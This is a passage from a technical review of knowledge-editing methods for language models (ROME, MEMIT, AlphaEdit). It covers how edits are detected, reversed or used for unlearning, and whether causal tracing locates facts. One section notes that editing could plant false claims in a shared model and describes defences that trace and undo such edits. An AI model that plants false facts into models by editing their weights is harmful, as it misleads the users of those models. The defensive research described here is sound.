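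A ROME edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. ROME edits only one fact at a time, while later editing methods handle many together. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, but some researchers have used editing to delete facts.

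Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested directly whether the old answers survive. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits. The mask sets some weights of the edited matrix to zero so that the model again prefers the original answer. They then applied it to 1,700 new edits. In GPT-2 XL, it removed 10% of the matrix's weights and made the original answer more probable than the inserted one in 82% of the new cases. In 77%, the model's top prediction was the same as before the edit. Masking also worked on Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, though for Qwen2.5 it removed 15.3% of the weights and restored the preference in only 68% of cases.

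The mask had no information about the particular test facts, so most of the old answers must have come from the model itself. However, the test facts covered the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask could have learned to favour common answers, such as English for someone's native language.

Holmov and colleagues also propose that ROME suppresses the old fact by capturing attention in later layers. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the push towards the inserted answer was about 35 times as strong as the push towards the original answer in the unedited model. Attention in later layers then picked up this signal, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for an edit to work, but that is too strong, because when they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, not to zero. Their main result,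 that the old answer usually survives a ROME edit, doesn't depend on the proposed mechanism.

### Detecting and reversing an edit

The strength of an edit also makes it visible in the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for ROME edits without using the original weights or any information about the edited fact. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. ROME adds one large rank-one piece, so it should be among the largest. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix had almost the same direction as the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would be identical). In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces.

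To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues delete the largest pieces and keep the rest of the matrix. They tried this on 310 edits and counted how often the next token matched the one that the model had produced before the edit:

| Model | Match after deleting 1 piece | Best match (up to 15 pieces) | Inserted answer remaining after 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
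| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 24.5% |

This method involves no training, so it can't have learned which answers are common. It therefore provides cleaner evidence than the mask does that the old association survives, at least in GPT-2 XL. A matching token is only a modest test of full recovery, though. For example, Llama 3 originally placed the athlete Tim Tebow with the New York Mets. After the edit to this fact was reversed, the model placed him with the New York Jets, which counts as a match because both answers begin with "New York".

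Youssef and colleagues also recovered the inserted answer from the edited matrix. They put each of 600 edited matrices into the model in turn and trained the other weights in that layer to output the inserted answer in response to a fixed, meaningless input. On new edits, this method identified the answer in 99.4% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 91.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. To tell whether a matrix has been edited, one can delete its top pieces and see how much the model's continuations of unrelated text change. For GPT-J, deleting between 0 and 15 pieces produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per text if the matrix had been edited and 1.37 if it had not. The edit is in one matrix because ROME put it there, so these results don't show where the model stored the original fact.

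These methods matter because someone could use ROME to plant false claims in a model and then share it. But they depend on the edit leaving an obvious trace. AlphaEdit, a later method, makes less pronounced edits, and Youssef and colleagues identified the answer it inserted in under 3% of cases and had to delete hundreds of pieces to reverse an edit. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also reports that detectors work well on ROME but generalise poorly to editing methods they were not trained on. It describes weight edits as hard to reverse without the original model, which is too pessimistic for single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL.

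Deleting whole pieces also removes any useful edits in the same matrix. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to undo only some of the edits. Their method shrinks entries within the top pieces, and learns which entries to shrink from a list of the facts to reverse. They made 100 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL with ROME and reversed 50. The next token returned to the original for 96% of those 50, and 74% of the other edits kept their output. When they deleted the top pieces entirely, only 21% of the other edits did. A simpler approach, using AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back, restored fewer of them (85%) but preserved more of the others (also 85%). So edits in the same matrix overlap, but it is possible to remove some and keep most of the others.

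## MEMIT and AlphaEdit: many edits at once, and editing used to delete

ROME changes one fact at a time, but updating a model would often mean changing thousands. Repeating ROME soon damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used ROME to make CounterFact edits to GPT-J one after another. It worked well for the first 10 edits, but its scores were already falling by 32. After 10,000 edits, the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were all about 50%, which is chance level because each score compares the probabilities of two answers.

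### Why repeated ROME edits damage a model

Each ROME edit slightly changes the outputs for other keys, and these changes add up. ROME's formula also has no term for facts edited earlier, so later edits can overwrite them.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, followed this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts and edited them in sequence. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily. The model gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, it broke down. It forgot nearly all the earlier edits and failed the ordinary tasks, and new edits no longer worked reliably.

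The breakdown came from a single edit that moved the layer's weights very far from their original values. Gupta and colleagues call this a disabling edit. The same edit broke a fresh model, so the earlier edits had not caused the problem. On average, disabling edits changed the layer about 400 times as much as normal ones. Gupta and colleagues considered disabling edits a fundamental limitation of ROME. In *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), Gupta and Anumanchipalli later traced them to an inconsistency in ROME's code.

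### MEMIT: a batch of facts across several layers

Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once. Unlike ROME, it solves for all the new facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

Take a single layer first. As before, $K$ and $V$ hold the stored keys and values, and $C = KK^\top$. Let $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts. MEMIT minimises the total error on old and new pairs:

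$$\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

The best $\hat{W}$ satisfies $\hat{W}(C + K_1K_1^\top) = VK^\top + V_1K_1^\top$. The old matrix satisfied $WC = VK^\top$, and subtracting that equation leaves

$$\hat{W} - W = R\,K_1^\top\,(C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $R$ is the change in output that the new facts require. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives. ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT treats any shortfall as an error to weigh against damage to the old pairs. In practice, Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ as an average over sample text multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old pairs count.

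For GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to MLP layers 3 to 8, so MEMIT edits all six:

1. For each fact, it uses gradient descent to find a hidden state at the subject's last token after layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. The six layers together must move the current hidden state to this target.
2. It updates layer 3 to supply one sixth of the required change for every fact.
3. It runs the model again, because the new layer 3 alters the input to the layers above, and measures how much of the change is still missing.
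4. It updates layer 4 to supply one fifth of the remainder, layer 5 one quarter, and so on, until layer 8 has to supply everything that is left.

Meng and colleagues compared the editors on 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J (all figures are percentages):

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
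| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

MEND kept its high neighbourhood score only because it hardly changed the model. Fine-tuning inserted the facts, but the model could no longer write normal text. MEMIT did well on all three measures, though it lost about 10 points on neighbouring subjects. It also worked on GPT-NeoX, with an efficacy of 97.2%. For small numbers of edits, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases better than MEMIT's, probably because ROME requires the new value exactly.

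MEMIT made all 10,000 edits in one batch. When Gupta and colleagues instead used it to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model broke down after about 1,400 edits. MEMIT still did better than ROME, in that the model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits, and the edits that triggered the breakdown did not break a fresh model.

### AlphaEdit: leaving preserved keys alone

MEMIT balances inserting new facts against preserving old ones, so its edits do some damage to the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this trade-off by allowing only updates that leave the outputs for preserved keys unchanged. If $K_0$ holds those keys, the update $\Delta$ must satisfy $\Delta K_0 = 0$, so that $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$.

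To find such updates, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction in which no preserved key has any component. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{U}$, the matrix $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$ projects any key onto the unused directions, which form the null space. It sends every preserved key to zero, so $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ for any $\Delta$. AlphaEdit then minimises

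$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the update small and the third protects the earlier edits. $P$ doesn't depend on the new facts, so AlphaEdit computes it only once.

The two-dimensional example from the section on ROME shows the effect. There $W$ was the identity matrix, and the edit had to map $k_* = (1, 1)$ to $v_* = (0, 2)$. Suppose that all preserved keys lie along $(1, 0)$. Then $P$ removes the first component of every key and keeps the second, so $Pk_* = (0, 1)$. Without the penalty on size, only one update gives the required output:

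$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs of the three methods are as follows. MEMIT here edits a single layer and uses the same $C$ as ROME did.

| Method | Output for the edited key (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
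| Before editing | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| ROME | (0, 2) | (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.8, 1.8) |
| MEMIT | (0.44, 1.56) | (0.89, 0.11) | (−0.44, 1.44) |
| AlphaEdit, simplified | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) |

MEMIT moves the output only five ninths of the way to the new value, because it balances the one new fact against the stored keys. AlphaEdit moves it all the way and leaves the output for $(1, 0)$ unchanged, but it changes the output for $(0, 1)$ more than the other methods do, since that is the only direction it can still use. With the size penalty included, AlphaEdit would move the output only halfway, to $(0.5, 1.5)$.

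In a real model the protection is approximate. Fang and colleagues built $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they treated any below 0.01 as zero. A fact whose key lies partly outside the directions of the Wikipedia sample is not guaranteed this protection.

They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
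|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit had the best scores in both models, but its neighbourhood score on Llama 3 still fell by more than 20 points. Neighbouring subjects are the hardest to protect because their keys may resemble the edited subject's key in the directions that the projection leaves open to change. Llama 3 kept its original performance on six general language tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, whereas the other editors had reduced it to nearly zero by 2,000.

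Some of AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT may come from the term that protects earlier edits. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave MEMIT the same kind of protection, and its efficacy was 99.6% after 2,000 edits to instruction-tuned Llama 3. But they did not measure damage to other facts, which the projection is meant to prevent. Fang and colleagues also added only the projection to MEMIT and two other editors, and the editing scores of these methods rose by 28% on average.

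### How far sequential editing had come by 2026

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) repeated the 2,000-edit experiment with the released code. Its three main CounterFact scores were within about one point of the originals, but the edited models wrote incoherent text, which those scores do not measure. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable bug in the text-generation code, but working around it did not fix the problem, so the editing itself may be partly responsible.

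They also tried AlphaEdit on five newer models. It worked best on Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.8%, a paraphrase score of 88.8% and a neighbourhood score that fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy reached only 45.3%. That model rescales the MLP output before adding it to the hidden state, and AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for this. Efficacy was also low on Phi-3, at 48.9%, but the unedited model already scored 46.4%. It preferred true answers only slightly more often than false ones, so this test is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

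For longer runs, they continued editing four of the models up to 10,000 facts. Efficacy changed as follows:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that around 5,000 edits may use up the null space. But this makes GPT-J's recovery hard to explain, since further edits should not repair a model that has no null space left. They leave open whether the recovery is a measurement error. The collapse at 5,000 edits, which was almost identical in four very different models, could also be a measurement error.

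The general tests are better evidence of damage because they don't depend on the CounterFact scores. Llama 3 8B started well on most of them but then declined, mainly after 5,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, its score had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J declined more gradually and did not collapse. AlphaEdit can therefore insert a few thousand facts in sequence in some models, but it may not work on a new model or for a much longer run.

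### Do edits rely on shortcuts?

High scores on the usual tests may not mean that a model has learned the new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. An edit could pass both the paraphrase and the neighbourhood test just by linking the name "Space Needle" to "Paris".

Gupta and colleagues had already seen signs of this. They used ROME to edit zsRE facts phrased as questions, then tested the same facts as sentences to complete. GPT-2 XL did not give the new answer about 70% of the time. After one edit, it answered "1904" when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with "April 15, 1869".

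Liu and colleagues tested for shortcuts more directly, with nine recent editors, two models and four datasets. One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After the edit, they gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which it should no longer complete with "English". In another test, they edited the model with the negated sentence and then used the plain prompt. Finally, they asked the edited model whether the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false.

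The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The first three columns of figures show how often the model produced the edit's target answer ("English" in the example), and the last shows how often it judged the new fact true.

| Dataset | Editor | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
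| | AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| zsRE | MEMIT | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | MEMIT | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 | 33.5 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | MEMIT | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| | AlphaEdit | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 | 65.8 |

On three of the datasets, the edited models usually gave the target answer whether or not the prompt contained "not". Liu and colleagues compare this to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which small, meaningless changes to the pixels of a panda picture make the classifier output "gibbon". They argue that editing also searches for the smallest change that produces the target answer, so it is likely to exploit shortcuts instead of changing the model's stored knowledge. They think this problem affects the whole approach of locating a fact and then editing it.

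The failure on negated prompts is less surprising because these editors write the new value at the last token of the subject. The edited layer therefore adds the same push towards "English" whether "is" or "is not" follows. Later layers would have to turn that push into the right answer, and the editing objective doesn't train them to do so.

But the evidence is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. They write that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets under negation, yet on Wiki-Counterfact the edited Llama 3 rarely gave the target answer to a negated prompt. Their text says such errors are more common on that dataset, which contradicts their own figures. Their tables also leave out the unedited models. Language models may handle "not" badly even for facts they learned in training, in which case the test would partly measure a general weakness. Before the edit, "is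 not English" was also a correct continuation. The test that edits with the negated sentence avoids this last problem, and the models did badly on it too.

The true-or-false test also has a flaw that lowers its scores. Liu and colleagues left out facts that the model classified as true both before and after the edit, which are successes, but kept those that changed from true to false. Even so, many of the scores were far below the efficacy scores. For example, MEMIT had an efficacy of 93.4% on CounterFact in Qwen2.5-7B, but the model classified only 37.3% of the new facts as true. On Wiki-Counterfact, however, AlphaEdit's two scores in Llama 3 were almost the same. The experiments show that many edits fail to carry over to closely related questions, but they don't identify a particular shortcut inside the model or show that every edit depends on one.

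### Using an edit to delete a fact

An editor can also be used for unlearning if the new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know". *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five editors used this way with four standard unlearning methods. The editors were ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE (which stores edits in a separate codebook) and WISE (which stores them in an added side memory). The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation (gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

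To test facts learned in pretraining, they had the models forget 40 of the 217 real-world questions in TOFU. To test knowledge learned in fine-tuning, they first trained the models on PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented contracts, and then had them forget 20. The scores below are for Llama-2-7B-chat and measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. A good method has a low forget score and a high retain score.

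| Method | Pretrained: forget | Pretrained: retain | Fine-tuned: forget | Fine-tuned: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
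| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

ROME and MEMIT left the model unusable on both datasets because it also lost the facts it should have kept. AlphaEdit had the best balance on pretrained facts and was least affected by rewording, which raised its forget score only from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with a rise from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE.

On fine-tuned knowledge, AlphaEdit erased most of the contracts that the model should have kept, and the older unlearning methods did better. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. A simpler explanation may be that AlphaEdit's projection protects keys from Wikipedia, which would not include invented contracts. Editing did better on pretrained facts, but not clearly in every model. In Mistral-7B, gradient difference had a forget score of 0.00 and a retain score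 of 0.52, against 0.26 and 0.66 for AlphaEdit. Subtracting the forget score from the retain score puts gradient difference ahead, 0.52 to 0.40.

ROME and MEMIT improved greatly when Li and colleagues made fewer, larger edits. Because many questions can share one refusal, the researchers joined 80 questions into 16 groups of five and made one edit per group. Both methods then nearly matched AlphaEdit on a score that combines forgetting and retention. This fits the earlier evidence that repeated edits cause much of the damage.

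The quality of the refusals also varied. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago". Li and colleagues then had the model write a suitable refusal to each question before the edit, and used these refusals as the new answers. Twenty volunteers rated AlphaEdit's replies as more relevant and slightly more trustworthy after this change. They also rated WISE's replies as more relevant, but slightly less trustworthy.

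None of this shows that the facts are gone from the weights. GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and store the edits elsewhere, so they can only suppress a fact. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the original weights, but they train the model to refuse, and a model can learn to refuse while the answer is still in its weights. Patil, Hase and Bansal found evidence of this in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), where they could sometimes still read a supposedly deleted answer from the model's intermediate layers.

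## Does causal tracing show where to edit?

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, pointed there. But the layer where the trace peaks varies a great deal between facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time. Many traces peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit (4 to 9), for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Both editors work well anyway, so Hase and colleagues asked whether an edit works better at a layer where that fact has a strong trace.

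### Comparing traces with edits, one fact at a time

They took a tenth of CounterFact and kept the facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they made separate ROME edits at nine of the model's 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28), then compared two numbers for each layer.

The first number is the tracing effect, here the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers. In one of their examples, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 after noise is added, so restoring it to 0.462 would be an effect of 0.5. They used the token with the largest effect at each layer. The second number is the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves. An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.20 to 0.60 achieves half of the possible increase, so it scores 0.5.

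At most layers, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace and the success of an edit there was close to zero. At layer 6 it was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts with a stronger trace there. The correlation would be positive if it helped to edit a fact where its trace is strong.

Hase and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, or from both:

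| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

R² is the share of the variation in edit success that a regression accounts for. Predicting the average score for each layer accounts for 94.7% of the variation, while the tracing effect alone accounts for 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the layer raises R² by 0.1 percentage points, even though the combined regression can weight the tracing effect differently at each layer.

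The figure of 0.947 mostly reflects ROME's poor performance at layer 28, the last layer tested. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But this can't fully explain why tracing added so little. For ROME's paraphrase scores, the choice of layer left most of the variation unexplained (R² of 0.279), and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 0.303.

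The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for traces taken only at the last subject token, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. Another explanation could be that most facts are spread over so many layers that an edit at any layer affects part of them. To test this, they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, but adding the tracing effect still raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929.

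### Five editing problems

Inserting a new answer may not depend on where the old one is stored, but other changes might. Hase and colleagues therefore compared five editing problems. Take the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which GPT-J completes with "Spain":

- Error injection is the usual kind of edit and makes a false answer, "Sweden", more probable.
- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer that it gave when noise damaged the subject.
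- Fact erasure makes "Spain" less probable.
- Fact amplification makes "Spain" more probable.
- Fact forcing makes "Spain" more probable when noise has damaged the subject.

These edits used ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, or fine-tuning of one or five MLP layers with a limit on how far each weight could change. The table gives the R² for predicting the rewrite score from the choice of layer alone, with the gain from adding the tracing effect in brackets.

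| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 0.756 (+0.002) | 0.775 (+0.002) | 0.947 (+0.001) | 0.677 (+0.001) |
| Tracing reversal | 0.067 (+0.000) | 0.751 (+0.001) | 0.294 (+0.015) | 0.212 (+0.006) |
| Fact erasure | 0.643 (+0.003) | 0.698 (+0.002) | 0.857 (+0.000) | 0.925 (+0.000) |
| Fact amplification | 0.383 (+0.010) | 0.424 (+0.011) | 0.880 (+0.000) | 0.905 (+0.001) |
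| Fact forcing | 0.697 (+0.027) | 0.634 (+0.032) | 0.422 (+0.003) | 0.345 (+0.009) |

Fact erasure is the closest of these to unlearning, and the one where location would be most expected to matter, because removing a fact seems to require changing the place where it is stored. Hase and colleagues tested erasure on the 489 facts whose correct answer had a probability of at least 2%, so that there was something to remove. With ROME and MEMIT, tracing did not significantly improve predictions of how well the erasure worked. With fine-tuning, the improvement was statistically significant but far too small to be useful. Tracing also added little to predictions of whether the erasure carried over to paraphrases (at most 0.005 in R²) or left neighbouring subjects alone (at most 0.009).

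But "erasure" in this experiment only means the right answer became less probable, which suppression would also achieve. Hase and colleagues did not run a relearning test or look for the answer in the model's hidden states. Their results show that tracing doesn't predict where it is easiest to stop a model from giving an answer. They do not show whether removing the fact would require changing the weights at the traced layers.

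The largest gain from tracing was 3.2 percentage points, for fact forcing with fine-tuning. Fact forcing is the problem most similar to causal tracing, since both start from a subject corrupted with noise and try to restore the right answer. Fact amplification has the same target answer but no noise in the prompt, and tracing added only about one percentage point there with fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues conclude that the noise explains the larger gain in fact forcing. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even for this problem they found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose one.

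### Why an edit can work at another layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can add enough to the hidden state to outweigh what other layers contribute earlier or later. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Their suggestion fits the evidence that the old answer usually survives a ROME edit.

One of Benz and colleagues' examples in GPT-2 XL shows what overriding could look like. They edited the model to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. The causal trace pointed to layer 7, but editing layer 17, the default in their software, worked about as well as editing layer 7. They then converted the hidden states after each layer into words. Before the edit, "South" became the top word only at layer 42. After the edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24, so the model did not seem to process the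 inserted answer the way it had processed the original one.

Hase and colleagues also point out a difficulty with their explanation. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones. Where a fact enters should therefore matter. ROME may avoid this problem because, at whichever layer it edits, it searches for a value that the later layers will turn into the new answer. Hase and colleagues leave the question to future work.

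"Does Localization Inform Editing?" still finds some value in causal tracing. Tracing helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the last subject token, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others, though the paper notes that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence for the choice of token too. In the paper's view, tracing shows where the model's hidden states carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene to change the model's answer.

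Their experiments cover two models with at most 6 billion parameters, short English prompts, and edits to whole MLP layers. Later work on unlearning argues that other kinds of localisation do help.

### Choosing a layer in newer models

If the choice of layer matters and traces don't predict the best one, the obvious alternative is to try edits at different layers. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, did this with a corrected version of ROME, three models and five datasets. They found the best layer for every fact separately, then the single layer that worked best on average. The single layer usually came close. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, for example, edits succeeded 98.7% of the time at the fixed layer and 100% at the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger on WikiBio, but the fixed layer still did much better there than layer selection by causal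 tracing:

| Edit success on WikiBio (%) | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Selection by causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0 | 82.6 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.0 | 85.4 | 68.2 |

This comparison gives the fixed layer an unfair advantage over tracing, because Datta and colleagues chose that layer by trying edits on the test facts. They report that layers chosen on separate facts also worked well, as did a method that takes less compute and uses gradients to predict a good layer without making any edits.

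The best layer to edit also depends on the metric. Hase and colleagues found that editing early-to-middle layers was generally better for changing the answer, but editing later layers caused less essence drift.

Park and Jo found much closer agreement between tracing and editing in one of their masked diffusion models. They used MEMIT to edit each block of four adjacent layers, then compared the edits' success with the tracing effects in the same blocks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures put the blocks in the same order, was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Dream's tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept working over a much wider range. Faulty tracing probably doesn't explain this mismatch, because Park and Jo's other two methods of locating recall closely agreed with the trace.

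Even the result for LLaDA is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, and a block of layers can be best on average for both recall and editing even if tracing a single fact does not help predict which layers are best for editing it. They also traced and edited different sets of facts, so they could not compare the two fact by fact. Neighbouring blocks share three of their four layers, which makes a smooth pattern and a high correlation more likely.

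In the end, Park and Jo chose their layers by trying edits. The best blocks were layers 4 to 7 in both diffusion models, 1 to 4 in Llama 3 and 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the trace peaked at the first token of the subject, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and only 62% at the first.

### Is a successful edit evidence of a location?

Meng and colleagues treated the success of ROME as evidence that middle MLP layers store facts. That argument is weaker if edits also succeed at most other layers. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines this kind of argument in a case where the evidence at first looked very strong. The paper covers truthfulness instead of single facts, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

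Wang and Veitch began with an existing method called inference-time intervention. It trains a linear probe on each attention head's output to distinguish truthful from false answers, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method pushes the outputs of those heads in the direction that separates truthful from false answers. This made the model more truthful. Doing the same at 16 randomly chosen heads often had no noticeable effect. They repeated this for 16 random selections, and the probe-selected heads did significantly better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

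But the method uses the same activations to select the heads and construct the edit. If a head's probe is inaccurate, the direction estimated for that head may be mostly noise, and the edit could fail for that reason alone. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the model to prefer truthful answers over false ones, using small weight updates that could act only through the chosen heads.

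With these better edits, training the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads the same way, and so did training many of the random sets. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them each matched the result of training all the heads. Probes on these five heads were not accurate. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage, on multiple-choice questions.

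A successful edit shows that one can change a behaviour at that location. Wang and Veitch argue that this is too weak to count as localisation if a random location works equally well. A much stricter standard would require showing that only this location works, or at least that the behaviour depends on it. Their result concerns truthfulness, which may be easier to influence from many places than a single fact is, so it doesn't necessarily apply to ROME. But Hase and colleagues found much the same pattern for facts, with ROME succeeding at nearly every layer they tried.

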